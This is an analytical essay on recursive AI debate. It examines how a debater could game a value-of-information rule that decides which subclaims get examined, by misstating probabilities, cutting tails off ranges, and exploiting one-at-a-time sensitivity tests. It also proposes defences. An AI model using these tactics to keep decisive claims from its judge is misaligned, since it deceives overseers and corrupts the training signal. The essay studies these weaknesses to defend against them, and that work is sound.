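# Gaming the value-of-information test that decides which subclaims an AI debate examines

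## Recursive debate and the test for dropping a subclaim

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate as a way to supervise AI systems on tasks so hard that a person can neither do them nor reliably tell a good answer from a bad one. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, and the judge's verdict decides which debater earns a reward. A judge who would miss a subtle flaw alone may still recognise it once a capable debater points it out. Debate is one approach to scalable oversight, the problem of giving accurate feedback to systems that know more, or reason better, than the people giving it.

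In a debate, both debaters see the question and each states an answer. They then take turns making brief statements, up to a fixed limit, and the judge reads the exchange and names the winner. The game is zero-sum, so each debater has a reason to expose the other's errors. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a choice of holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The dispute has narrowed to the passport, so the judge never hears about the beaches in Bali or the summers in Alaska.

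In the original proposal, the debaters choose their own answers and may agree. For experiments, though, Irving and colleagues assign one debater the truth and the other a lie. For studying how a debater might cheat, it is also convenient to assume that one debater is honest, the other is dishonest, and the judge does not know which is which.

Whether honesty wins depends on the 2018 proposal's central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as something to test, and ran a small test themselves. The judge was an image classifier that was given only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It named the digit correctly 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were picked at random, and 88.9 percent of the time when two debaters, each committed in advance to a different digit, took turns choosing them. Without that commitment, the liar could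 change its answer as the game went on, and accuracy was only 74.4 percent.

Results from debates in ordinary language are less consistent and vary with the judge. The title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gives its main finding. In one of its comparisons, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from about 85 to 90 percent and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from about 85 to 79 percent, although the drop was not statistically significant.

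### One path through a large argument

Long arguments also require recursion. A debater breaks a large claim into smaller subclaims, and one of these becomes the topic of the next round, where the debater defending it breaks it down again. The recursion ends when the remaining claim is simple enough for the judge to settle.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with prime numbers. Suppose Alice gives a false count of the primes below a million, and the judge doesn't want to count them. The rules require Alice to also state how many lie in the lower half of the range, and the judge subtracts to get the count for the upper half. Since the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too. Bob names that half, Alice splits it again, and after about twenty rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge can then find out who lied by testing whether that number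 is prime.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an everyday version. One debater has written a large change to a piece of software, and the other reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns a wrong value. The programmer traces the function step by step. The reviewer disputes one step, a call to a software library, and the programmer cites the library's documentation. The reviewer answers that the version in use differs from the documented one. A human judge can look up the version number in a minute, without having read the rest of the code.

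In both examples, the debate leaves almost the whole argument unexamined. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) shows that if every claim splits into q subclaims and the debate runs d levels deep, a complete examination has to visit q^d endpoints. One of the paper's examples is a claim that rests on 99 published papers. If each of those papers rested on 99 subclaims, and each of these on 99 more, there would be 970,299 claims at the bottom, and a single debate would reach only one of them.

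Such a small sample can be trusted because opponents chose it. Irving and colleagues compare debate to Go, where the best opening move depends on every possible continuation, yet one game between two strong players is evidence about which opening was better. The inference holds only if the debate examines the weakest part of the argument. If it recurses into a sound subclaim and leaves a false one unexamined, it produces a confident verdict for the wrong side. The method therefore depends heavily on how the next subclaim is chosen.

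Published protocols leave the choice of subclaim to one of the debaters or to a random draw. Another option, familiar from decision analysis, is to estimate how much settling each subclaim would improve the final decision and debate those that score high. Li and colleagues' account of earlier debate protocols describes none that works this way, and no published experiment appears to have tried it. The idea is still a natural one, because the judge's time is scarce, most subclaims in a long argument hardly matter, and economists have had a way to measure the value of information to a decision for sixty years.

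### Facts and value weights

Many questions worth debating end in a decision, such as whether to permit a new food additive. Some of the subclaims are factual, like whether the additive damages the liver at the permitted dose. If the answer would change the decision, the subclaim is a crux. Evidence can settle a factual crux, at least in principle, and two debaters can argue about it before a judge.

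Other inputs are value weights, which are numbers for how good or bad an outcome is compared with others. For example, no laboratory can determine how much cheaper food would have to become to make up for one case of liver disease. Somebody with authority over the decision has to choose that number, and a debater can at most propose one.

Health economists' formulas separate uncertain facts from the value placed on health. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, define the net benefit of a policy as its health effect times a willingness to pay, minus its cost. The analyst gives probability distributions to the uncertain facts that determine the health effect and the cost, while the decision maker supplies the willingness to pay. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises on whether the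 health service should fund a treatment, uses about £20,000 to £30,000 for a year of life in good health.

Real subclaims often mix facts with value judgments. "The harm would be severe" combines a factual claim about how many people would fall ill with a judgment about how much each illness counts. A judge who accepts such a subclaim without splitting it loses the chance to have the factual part debated.

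A debate also needs an aggregator, which Li and colleagues describe as a simple rule, agreed by everyone at the start, that turns the answers to the subclaims into an answer to the larger claim. It might be "true if every subclaim is true" or "true if most are". For a decision, the obvious aggregator compares the options' expected values. It multiplies each outcome's value weight by its probability, adds up the results for each option, and picks the option with the highest total. Irving and colleagues worried about arguments that combine several lines of evidence, since a debate follows only one. They proposed that one debater summarise the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. They expected this to work when the parts combine by something as simple as addition, but were less sure about the general case. An expected value is a sum, so it is one of the cases where they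 expected the method to work, provided that the numbers entering it are right.

### The value of information

The value of information is the expected gain from learning the answer to a question before deciding instead of deciding without it. The standard definition goes back to the decision analyst Ronald Howard in 1966. As Poh and Horvitz (2013), in *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value*, restate it, it is a price: the most that a decision maker would pay to learn an uncertain quantity before acting. For someone who cares only about average results, the price for learning an input X comes to

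VoI(X) = E[ max over options of E(payoff | X) ] − max over options of E(payoff)

where E stands for the expected, or probability-weighted average, value. To get the first term, imagine learning X, picking the best option for that particular answer, and averaging the results over all the answers X might have. The second term is the best that one choice, made now and kept whatever X turns out to be, can achieve.

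The difference is never negative. Poh and Horvitz's proof amounts to writing the payoffs in a table with a row for each option and a column for each state of the world. Taking the best entry in every column can't yield less than staying in a single row. The two yield the same if one row is best in every column, which is the case that matters for dropping subclaims. Jackson and colleagues point out that information only has value if it changes the decision, and in this case learning the state doesn't change it.

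In their own worked example, much of the uncertainty is not worth resolving in this sense. A transport policy would halve the fine-particle pollution from traffic, and the decision maker will adopt it if it is expected to prevent more than 500 strokes a year. The model's best estimate is 375, so the policy would be rejected, but anything from about 120 to 800 is plausible. Learning that the true figure is 450 would raise the estimate by a fifth but not change the decision, so the gain would be zero. Learning that it is 700 would reverse the decision, with a gain of 200 strokes prevented beyond the minimum that justifies the policy's cost. The value of information is the probability-weighted average of all such gains, most of which are zero.

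Oakley, Brennan and colleagues (2010) note in *Simulation Sample Sizes for Monte Carlo Partial EVPI Calculations* that the same equation applies when X is a group of inputs learned together. "Given X" then means given the answers to all of them at once. Jackson and colleagues needed this for the curve relating pollution to stroke. Its four parameters are estimated from the same data, so it would make little sense to ask what one of them alone is worth. The value of a group requires its own calculation because it is not, in general, the sum of its members' values.

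Poh and Horvitz show that if Y affects the outcome only through X, and the decision influences neither, then learning Y is worth at most as much as learning X. This applies to the subclaims beneath a crux in a debate. A particular animal study, for example, matters to the additive decision only as evidence about liver damage, so it can score no higher than the crux and will usually score lower. A fixed threshold therefore gets harder to pass with each level of the argument.

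Two technical points affect how far to rely on the number, and the first is attitude to risk. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* compares Howard's price with another common measure, the increase in expected utility. It proves that the two rank questions identically across different decisions only if the decision maker is risk-neutral, meaning indifferent between a gamble and its average result. The example below assumes risk neutrality, so the measures coincide and the value of information is directly comparable with a cost in the same unit.

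The other source of error is computation. Large models have no neat formula, so the textbook method is to draw a value of X, draw many values of everything else, find the best option, and repeat. Oakley and colleagues show that too few of the inner draws bias the answer upwards, because taking the maximum of several noisy averages tends to select one that noise has inflated. In their most complex case, a model of multiple sclerosis treatment, the necessary number of draws was too large to run. Jackson and colleagues describe one of the faster methods, which needs only a single set of simulated values. Because the bias is upward, an honest mistake of using too few draws tends to keep a subclaim in the debate. A decisive subclaim that scores far too low therefore needs another explanation.

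### The dropping rule and a worked example

Debating a subclaim costs something: the judge's hours, computing time, a place in a debate that has room for few topics. Call this cost k. The rule to examine is the plainest one that decision analysis suggests:

*Drop a subclaim if its value of information is below k.*

Dropping, or pruning, a subclaim means leaving it out of the recursion, so nobody ever examines it. Poh and Horvitz call the value of information minus its cost the net value, and the rule amounts to dropping any subclaim with a negative net value.

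In this example, which uses made-up numbers to keep the arithmetic short, a judge must approve or reject a policy. The one crux, C, is that the policy has a certain harmful effect. Approval gains b = 10 if C is false and loses h = 90 if C is true. Rejection gives 0 either way. Debating C reduces the payoff by k = 2. The prior, p, is the probability, before any debate about C, that C is true.

Approval then has an expected value of

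(1 − p)·b − p·h

and the two options are equally good when this equals zero. Solving for p gives the break-even probability

p* = b / (b + h) = 10 / 100 = 0.1

The judge should approve the policy only if the probability of harm is below 0.1, because the harm would be nine times as large as the benefit.

Suppose the judge could learn whether C is true before deciding. The judge would approve if C were false, gaining b, and reject if C were true, losing nothing. The expected result with this knowledge is (1 − p)·b. The value of the knowledge depends on what the judge would have done without it.

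When p is above 0.1, the judge would have rejected the policy, for a result of 0. The gain from knowing is therefore (1 − p)·b, the expected benefit of harmless policies that the judge would otherwise have blocked.

If p is below 0.1, the judge would have approved, and the expected result would have been (1 − p)·b − p·h. Subtracting this from (1 − p)·b leaves p·h, the expected harm that knowledge would have prevented.

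At any p the smaller of the two expressions is the one that applies, so a single formula covers both cases:

VoI = min( p·h, (1 − p)·b )

At p = 0.2, for instance, approval has an expected value of 8 − 18 = −10, so the judge rejects. Learning the truth about C is then worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, four times the cost of the debate. This value peaks at the break-even probability, where both expressions equal 9.

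| Probability that C is true | Expected value of approving | Better option | Value of information | Result under the rule (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9 | approve | 0.9 | drop |
| 0.05 | 5 | approve | 4.5 | debate |
| 0.10 | 0 | either | 9 | debate |
| 0.20 | −10 | reject | 8 | debate |
| 0.50 | −40 | reject | 5 | debate |
| 0.90 | −80 | reject | 1 | drop |

C falls below the threshold when p·h < k, which means p < 2/90 (about 0.022), or when (1 − p)·b < k, which means p > 0.8. Between these two values of p, C is worth debating.

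This shape does not depend on these particular numbers. Iskandar (2026) proves in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* that the value of perfect information is always a concave function of the probabilities. For a single yes-or-no crux, this means the value rises to a peak, which may be flat, and then falls. It is lowest at the ends, where somebody is already nearly certain, so a confident probability in either direction takes a subclaim out of the debate.

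When the numbers are reported honestly, the rule is sensible. Suppose there are a hundred separate policies, each with a probability of 0.01 that C is true. Without debates, the judge approves them all, and on average one of them does 90 units of harm. Holding a hundred debates would have meant a loss of 200 units. Dropping C every time is therefore the better choice, even though it will sometimes look like a mistake afterwards.

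The formula also overstates the value of debating C, because it assumes the debate reveals whether C is true. If the judge instead reaches the right verdict on C nine times in ten, whether C is true or false, then at p = 0.2 the judge approves a harmless policy in 72 percent of cases and a harmful one in 2 percent. The debate is then worth 7.2 − 1.8 = 5.4 instead of 8. If the judge is right only three times in four, the debate is worth 6 − 4.5 = 1.5, which is too little to justify holding it. Jackson and colleagues would call these values of sample information, which can't exceed the value of perfect information. So a subclaim that fails the test with accurate inputs, when considered on its own, would also fail with a fallible judge. If the rule goes badly wrong, the inputs are more likely to be the cause than the formula.

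### Where the inputs come from

The rule's inputs are a prior, sometimes a range for that prior, the value weights, the structure of the argument and the cost. For each input, it matters who supplies it and who can check it.

The debaters would most naturally supply **the prior**, because they know more about the subject than the judge. Irving and colleagues already suggested that when an argument rests on several pieces of weak evidence, debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if its defender has overstated it. An opponent can contest a prior in the same way if the protocol gives it a turn to do so, but the judge would have difficulty checking the prior alone. Learning whether C is true doesn't settle whether the prior was fair. If a debater gave a harmful effect a probability of 0.02 and the effect then turns up, the estimate may still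 have been fair.

The prior also affects both the ranking of the options and the value of information, as Iskandar points out. In the base example, a prior of 0.01 makes approval look attractive and the debate about C look like a waste of time. An analyst who doubted the ranking therefore couldn't use the value of information as an independent check on it.

**The range** is for cases where no single prior is defensible, as in Iskandar's example of two respectable evidence reviews that disagree. A debater could report that p lies between, say, 0.01 and 0.3. Because the value of information is concave in p, its lowest value over such a range is always at one of the ends, here 0.9, while its highest may lie inside the range, here 9 at the break-even point. With k = 2, the test drops C if it uses the lowest value and keeps C if it uses the highest. So the protocol must fix beforehand which value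 counts, and someone must be able to argue that the range is too narrow. Realistically, that is the other debater, as with the prior.

**The value weights** are for the judge, or whoever the judge acts for, to set. In principle this makes them the easiest input to protect, because the judge can refuse to take them from a debater. But a judge who has never thought about how bad liver disease is compared with expensive food may welcome a suggestion. The judge can sometimes compare the suggestion with an outside standard, such as the British figure for a year of healthy life. The facts behind a weight, such as the number of people affected, can be debated like any others.

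**The structure of the argument** means the list of subclaims and the aggregator. A debater writes the list, since debaters break down the claim in all recursive protocols. Li and colleagues require that human judgment can verify that the aggregator will yield the right answer to the claim if given right answers to the subclaims. The protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues also requires stability, which means that small errors in the subclaims can cause only a proportionately small error in the conclusion. Neither condition concerns how the importance of the argument is spread over the subclaims, so a list can meet both conditions even if every subclaim on it has a low score.

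**The cost**, k, is up to whoever runs the debate. It is the best-documented input, since hours and computing bills can be counted, but setting it also requires a value judgment. Because the rule compares k with b and h, somebody has to decide how many hours of a judge's time equal one unit of harm. A lower k narrows the range of priors for which C is dropped. At k = 0.5, the prior would have to be below about 0.006 or above 0.95. Irving and colleagues proposed saving human time by training a model to predict the judge's verdicts, which would lower k but reduce accuracy somewhat.

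### Why a dropped crux is worse than a lost argument

In a debate, the opponent can challenge a false statement on the next turn. Bob could answer Alice's objection that the passport would come too late, and the reviewer could point to the version number when the programmer relied on the wrong documentation. Each false statement can become the subject of a further round, where the liar must defend it with narrower and narrower claims until the judge can check for herself.

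Debaters don't examine a subclaim again after it is dropped. If C is dropped because its stated prior was too low, the debate moves on to other topics, and every statement about them may be true. The honest debater can win each of those exchanges without addressing the error. The judge then combines the answers, using the stated probability for C, and approves the policy. A reader of the transcript would notice nothing wrong unless they already had independent grounds to doubt the prior.

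Suppose the honest prior is 0.2. If the debaters argue about C before a judge who errs 10 percent of the time, a harmful policy gets through in 2 percent of cases, for an expected loss of 1.8. If C is dropped and the policy goes through unexamined, a harmful policy gets through in 20 percent of cases, for an expected loss of 18.

A flaw in a crux can go undetected even when the debaters argue about it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues built their protocol to deal with obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that there is a flaw but neither can locate it. Even then, the subclaims have been open to challenge, and an honest debater can tell the judge that something is wrong. Dropping the crux removes that opportunity. It also corrupts the training signal, because the debaters are rewarded according to the verdict. The debater whose low estimate got the crux dropped wins the debate, and training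 makes it more likely to give such an estimate again.

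## Misstated probabilities and ranges

Suppose the evidence about C, fairly read, supports a probability of 0.2, but the debater arguing for approval says 0.02. Settling C is worth 8 at a probability of 0.2, but only 0.02 × 90 = 1.8 at the stated probability. That is just under the debate's cost of 2, so the rule drops C. The judge then approves, because approval appears to have an expected value of 9.8 − 1.8 = 8. At a probability of 0.2, its expected value is 8 − 18 = −10. A judge who settled C first could have expected 8, or 6 after subtracting the cost of the debate.

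The false number lowered the score and also moved the prior across the break-even probability of 0.1, so the judge approved a policy it would have rejected under the honest prior. If the number had only lowered the score, the judge would have skipped the debate and rejected the policy, for a result of 0.

A smaller lie, such as 0.05, would have failed because the rule would still send C to debate, even though approval would already look better than rejection. To keep C out of the debate, the debater has to report a probability below the cut-off of about 0.022, a ninth of the honest figure.

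| Stated probability | Value of information on that number | Result under the rule (k = 2) | Judge's decision | Expected result if the true probability is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (honest) | 8 | debate | depends on C | 6 |
| 0.05 | 4.5 | debate | depends on C | 6 |
| 0.02 | 1.8 | drop | approve | −10 |
| 0.85 | 1.5 | drop | reject | 0 |

The lower cut-off is k/h, so it falls as the harm grows. With a harm of 900 instead of 90, the debater would have to claim a probability of about 0.002. This protects high-stakes cruxes somewhat, but probably not much, because few judges have the experience to tell whether 0.002 or 0.02 is the more reasonable estimate.

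The debater arguing for rejection can use the same method in the other direction by overstating the probability, as the last row shows. At a stated probability of 0.85, the rule drops C and the judge blocks the policy. Compared with settling C at no cost, the overstatement loses 8, while the understatement loses 18.

Before anyone knows whether C is true, the debater for rejection has more to gain from lying, although that debater's lie does less harm. If the judge always settled C correctly, approval would win 80 percent of the time and rejection 20 percent. Getting C dropped raises either figure to 100 percent. The incentives change if the debaters know more than the prior suggests. A debater who knows that C is true but has to argue for approval expects to lose any competent debate about C, so stating a low prior may be the only way to win.

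### Ranges that stop short

A debater who expects a single number to be challenged can offer a range instead. Analysts often use the range test as a quick substitute for calculating the value of information. They vary one input over its stated range, hold the others fixed, and see whether the preferred option changes. If it never does, they treat the input as unimportant.

Suppose the debater for approval puts p between 0.01 and 0.08. The whole range lies below 0.1, so approval is the better choice at every value in it and C fails the range test. But by the full calculation, settling C is worth 0.045 × 90 = 4.05 at the middle of the range, twice what the debate costs.

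The disagreement arises because the range test covers only better estimates of p, such as 0.01 or 0.08. A debate about C is supposed to settle whether C is true, which would move the probability to 0 or 1. The test leaves out a probability of 1, the one result that would change the judge's mind, because 1 is far outside the stated range.

A formula in *A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis* (Felli and Hazen, 1999) shows the same thing. It gives the value of information as the probability that learning an input changes the decision, multiplied by the average gain in payoff when it does. Here the first factor is only 0.045, but the second is 90. *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information* (Felli and Hazen, 1998) had already objected that the usual measures of sensitivity considered only the first factor.

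Their 1999 article compares the two approaches on a published model of treatments for a throat cancer. The model favoured surgery followed by radiation, which it valued at 108 extra quality-adjusted weeks of life. Its authors had varied several inputs over plausible ranges and judged the choice sensitive to five of them. Felli and Hazen put probability distributions on the inputs and calculated what perfect knowledge of each would be worth. For each of the five, it was worth less than 1.2 percent of the 108 weeks. The input most worth knowing was the chance of disease-free survival after radiation, which was not among the five.

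Felli and Hazen based the distributions on their own reading of the original article, so the result depends partly on their judgement. They also report that conventional tests usually overstate sensitivity, so an honest range test in a debate would mostly waste the judge's time on too many subclaims. But the missed input shows that such tests can also make the dangerous error of understating sensitivity, and a debater who chooses the range can cause that error on purpose.

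Ranges allow a stronger attack when the uncertain quantity is an amount. Suppose a different policy has a benefit of 10 and a harm that is 5 with probability 0.9 and 100 with probability 0.1. The expected harm is 4.5 + 10 = 14.5, so the judge should reject the policy. A judge who learned the harm first could approve the policy when the harm is 5, for a net gain of 5, so this information is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. But suppose the debater for approval states that the harm is between 0 and 9. Every harm in that range is smaller than the benefit, so approval is the best option throughout the range and the calculated value of information is zero.

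If the debater had admitted that the harm could be 100 but given this a probability of 0.02, the value would have been 0.02 × 90 = 1.8, and a debate that needed slightly fewer resources would have been worth holding. With the tail cut off, no debate is worth holding, however few resources it needs. The lie is also hard to expose afterwards, because nine times out of ten the harm is 5, well inside the range. The debater could even truthfully call 0 to 9 a 90 percent interval.

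The 1987 Channel Tunnel prospectus gave investors an estimate of this kind. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, quote the directors calling 10 percent a reasonable allowance for unforeseen circumstances. The tunnel cost twice the forecast. The World Bank had seen enough such estimates to name the method the EGAP principle, short for "everything goes according to plan".

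A range can also omit extreme values by mistake. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, 2012) recounts the case of Yucca Mountain, a planned American store for radioactive waste. Its safety model combined 286 smaller models and assumed that water seeped through the rock at 0.02 to 1 millimetre a year. Investigators then found a chlorine isotope from atmospheric bomb tests at the depth of the store, so water must have got there within decades. The estimate rose to around three metres a year, some 3,000 times the top of the range. The modellers had treated the rock as uniform, though it was full of cracks. Varying the seepage rate between the stated limits could not have revealed this error.

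Saltelli and colleagues also criticise the practice of varying one input at a time, which they find even in leading scientific journals. They borrow an analogy from a book on the misuse of averages, which says that you have to shake all the ladders in a scaffold together to find out whether it is safe.

The same thing can happen in the base example. Suppose the best estimate of p is 0.05 but it could be 0.09, and the best estimate of the harm is 90 but it could be 180 because twice as many people may be exposed. Approval still has an expected value of 1 if only p is raised and 0.5 if only the harm is raised, so each input looks unimportant when tested alone. Raising both lowers the expected value to −7.1 and reverses the decision.

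The gap widens with the number of inputs. The possible values of ten inputs form a ten-dimensional box, which can be scaled so that all sides are equal, with the best estimates at the centre. Every point that a one-at-a-time test can reach lies inside the largest ball that fits in the box, and that ball fills only a quarter of one percent of the box. A debater could therefore report ten individually defensible ranges and still be confident that such a test would find nothing.

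### What interested parties do with the inputs

Nobody appears to have tried these attacks on AI debaters. But people with a stake in a decision have supplied inputs to decision models for decades, and other researchers have compared those inputs with more independent estimates.

The largest comparison comes from health economics. Studies of whether a drug is good value estimate the extra cost of gaining one year of life in good health, and drug companies often fund them. In *Industry sponsorship bias in cost effectiveness analysis*, Xie and Zhou (2022) analyzed 8,192 such studies from a registry, 2,437 of them industry-funded. After adjusting for disease and study design, they found that industry-funded studies had about twice the odds of reporting a cost below $50,000 and more than three times the odds of reporting one below $150,000. Among treatments that were both more effective and more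 expensive than the alternative, industry-funded studies reported costs 33 percent lower than other studies did.

Companies may choose to fund studies of their better products, and this kind of data can't rule that out. But the inputs seem to matter too. Xie and Zhou found the difference in studies based on models, where analysts choose inputs from many sources and project them into the future. They found no significant difference in studies that used patient data collected during a clinical trial.

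*Comparing Manufacturer Submitted and Pan-Canadian Oncology Drug Review Reanalysed Incremental Cost-Effectiveness Ratios* (Saluja, Jiao and colleagues, 2021) avoids the problem of product choice by comparing estimates from two sources for the same drug. In Canada, a manufacturer seeking public funding for a cancer drug submits a model, and a panel of independent health economists reworks it to give a lower and an upper estimate. In 73 cases, the manufacturers' average cost per healthy year was about C$134,000, while the panel's lower and upper estimates averaged C$166,000 and C$365,000. Only 26 percent of the manufacturers' figures fell inside the panel's range. At a limit of C$100,000, 34 percent of the drugs counted as good value on the manufacturers' figures, 22 percent on the panel's lower estimates and 5 percent on its upper ones.

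The two sides mostly agreed about the extra cost of the drugs and disagreed about their effectiveness. The panel's most common objection, raised in 50 of the 73 cases, was that the model covered too many years. Some models projected patients surviving for 30 to 40 years, which the panel considered clinically implausible. Here the manufacturers had added a long tail of survival, because this tail helped their case. The panel's estimates may also be wrong, and some of the gap between the two sides could come from the panel's caution.

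*Appraisals by Health Technology Assessment Agencies of Economic Evaluations* makes a similar comparison, with similar results. In Canada, manufacturers' models estimated an average gain of 1.30 healthy years from cancer drugs, against 0.78 in the agency's reanalyses. In Britain, the figures were 1.17 and 0.68. The reanalyses covered somewhat fewer drugs, so the averages are not perfectly comparable.

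Infrastructure forecasts can be checked against what the projects end up costing. Flyvbjerg and colleagues compared the estimate at the time of the decision to build with the final cost for 258 transport projects. The estimate was too low in 86 percent of cases. Final costs were on average 28 percent higher than estimated across all projects and 45 percent higher for rail. The estimates had not become more accurate in 70 years.

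In *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021) extended this work to 2,062 public investments in 104 countries. On average, rail projects cost 40 percent more than forecast and carried 34 percent fewer passengers. The overruns also had a fat tail, meaning that extreme ones were much more common than under a normal distribution. A forecaster who gives a narrow range around a best guess therefore leaves out the cases that cause most of the harm.

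But Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) prove in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* that a record like this can arise without any bias in the original forecasts. Suppose forecasters make random errors that average zero over all proposals, and the government builds the projects with the best forecasts. Projects whose forecasts were too favourable are more likely to be chosen, so the completed ones will disappoint on average. A stricter standard for selection makes the disappointment larger. Eliasson and Fosgerau accept that deception also happens, but argue that overruns alone do not prove it.

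The same selection effect applies to the dropping rule. If honest debaters estimate the value of many subclaims with random errors, and the rule drops those with low scores, the dropped subclaims will on average be worth more than their scores. Some will be worth debating, so discovering one later would not show that anyone had lied.

### Auditing the model

Saltelli and colleagues propose sensitivity auditing to deal with distorted inputs. An ordinary sensitivity analysis measures how a model's result responds to its inputs. An audit also examines where the inputs and their ranges came from. The auditor follows seven rules: watch for models used as rhetoric, look for hidden assumptions, check for understated or inflated uncertainty, find the sensitive assumptions before a critic does, aim for transparency, make sure the model addresses the right problem, and explore all the assumptions together.

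The third rule addresses misstated ranges. It rests on the econometrician Edward Leamer's standard that a conclusion is sturdy only if the range of assumptions is wide enough to be credible and the resulting range of conclusions is narrow enough to be useful. A debater can always get a narrow range of conclusions by choosing a range of assumptions too narrow to be credible, as with the range of 0 to 9.

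In one such audit, reviewers examined a Dutch government institute's estimate that overhead power lines cause 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases of childhood leukaemia a year. They listed 35 assumptions behind the figure and graded the support for each. The assumptions expected to affect the result most also tended to have the weakest support, and the most doubtful ones were hidden in numbers the institute had taken from other disciplines.

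The judge in a debate could use this grading by requiring a debater who states 0.02 to say whether the figure comes from direct measurement, a comparison with similar cases or a guess. Even a judge who knows little about the subject can see that a guess is a poor reason to leave C unexamined. *Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?* (2017) recommends that an audit also cover motives, which is easy in a debate because both sides want to win.

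However, the evidence for sensitivity auditing comes from cases like these, not from trials showing that audited models lead to better decisions. The Dutch review also required a workshop of experts. If a debate about C requires too many resources, an audit of that size will too.

### Lying and overconfidence

The rule drops C at a stated probability of 0.02 whether the debater is lying or mistaken, but the remedy depends on which it is.

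Flyvbjerg and colleagues argued that lying explained their figures best. They reasoned that honest errors should fall on both sides of zero and shrink with experience, and that a whole profession was unlikely to stay naively optimistic for 70 years. Eliasson and Fosgerau's proof undermines the point about both sides of zero, since selection alone can push errors to one side. Confessions are better evidence of intent. The planning researcher Martin Wachs interviewed planners, engineers and economists who had worked on American transit projects, and in case after case they told him they had had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) identifies only one other study that got forecasters to talk about this, a set of British interviews from 2004. Both samples are small, and Wachs himself called most of his evidence circumstantial.

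The emphasis had changed by 2021, when Flyvbjerg and Bester still listed deliberate misrepresentation among the causes but gave at least as much weight to optimism and overconfidence.

Arguing for a side can be enough to produce a sincere bias. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) studied experienced debaters at international competitions, where the organisers assign sides at random. The debaters came to hold factual beliefs that favoured their assigned side, and became more confident in its position. Prior conviction can't explain this, because the sides were random. The effect was smaller than in laboratory studies, but it persisted despite an hour of exchanging arguments and a tenfold increase in the reward for accuracy.

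Language models also overstate their chances of winning debates. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 debates among ten models on six policy motions and had each model privately estimate its chance of winning after every speech. Since one side has to lose, the two sides' estimates should average about 50 percent. They averaged 72.9 percent after the opening speeches and 83.3 percent at the end. In 61.7 percent of the debates, both sides' final estimates were 75 percent or more. When models debated copies of themselves and the instructions gave their chance of winning as exactly 50 percent, their average estimate still rose from 50 to 57.1 percent.

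The private setting removed the most obvious reason to bluff, so this looks more like overconfidence than deceit, although the models' written reasoning did not always match the number they gave. The study is limited as evidence about priors because its models date from early 2025 or before, and they were forecasting their chances of winning rather than the probability of a fact. A model could overrate its chances with a judge and still have a fair idea of how likely liver damage is.

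A penalty for false forecasts may deter a liar, but it will do less to correct a debater who believes the false number, as the tenfold reward suggests. Questioning may not help much either, because a sincere debater isn't hiding anything. Training can produce both kinds of debater, because rewarding low estimates also strengthens any sincere tendency to believe that inconvenient harms are unlikely.

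Reference class forecasting can correct estimates without any knowledge of the forecaster's motives. An analyst collects similar past projects, measures how wrong their forecasts were, and adjusts the new forecast accordingly. Flyvbjerg and Bester recommend this method, and Britain and Denmark require it for some public projects. A judge could adjust debaters' priors in the same way if there were a record of how accurate their earlier estimates for similar subclaims had been. For a new kind of question, such as the long-term effects of an untested technology, there may be no such record.

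### Testing over both debaters' numbers

Another defence is to have both debaters state a probability for C. The judge calculates the value of information at every point between the two probabilities and drops C only if the value is below k throughout. If the debaters state 0.02 and 0.2, the range includes the break-even point of 0.1, where the value is 9, so C goes to debate.

This protects C whenever one debater reports the true probability. The judge then considers the true value of information, so the highest value considered is at least that large. A subclaim that merits a debate under the true probability will therefore get one, whatever probability the other debater reports.

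The judge has to consider the whole interval between the debaters' probabilities. If one debater says 0.02 and the other 0.85, settling C is worth 1.8 at the first number and 1.5 at the second. Both values are below 2, so a judge who checked only the two ends would drop C, even though the debaters disagree about what to do. Averaging the numbers can also lead the judge to drop C. If the honest probability is 0.04, settling C is worth 3.6, but an opponent who says 0 brings the average down to 0.02 and the value down to 1.8.

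The same method works when a debater leaves out the tail of a distribution. If one debater gives the harm of 100 a probability of 0.1 and the other gives it 0, the judge considers every probability from 0 to 0.1. The value of information peaks at about 4.7 when the probability is about 0.05, so the debate still examines how large the harm is.

Overconfidence does less damage under this test than under a single stated prior. Debaters who persuade themselves of their own side tend to err in opposite directions, so the truth tends to lie between their estimates. The test can fail when both err in the same direction. If the truth is 0.2 and the debaters honestly say 0.01 and 0.02, the rule drops C. This is a realistic worry for two copies of one model, which learned from the same data and may share its gaps. At Yucca Mountain, two debaters who both assumed the rock was uncracked would have agreed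 on the wrong range.

However, the defence also lets either debater get almost any crux debated. In the earlier example of a hundred policies with an honest probability of 0.01, dropping the crux every time was the better choice. If the debater for rejection says 0.5 each time, every interval runs from 0.01 to 0.5, and every crux scores 9 and is debated. The hundred debates cost 200 and prevent an expected harm of 90.

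Companies have used this tactic against regulators. Saltelli and colleagues' examples include the tobacco industry, which exaggerated the uncertainty about the effects of smoking, and firms that did the same with beryllium, a toxic metal, to delay stricter exposure limits. Keeping the question open was enough, so neither had to prove its product safe.

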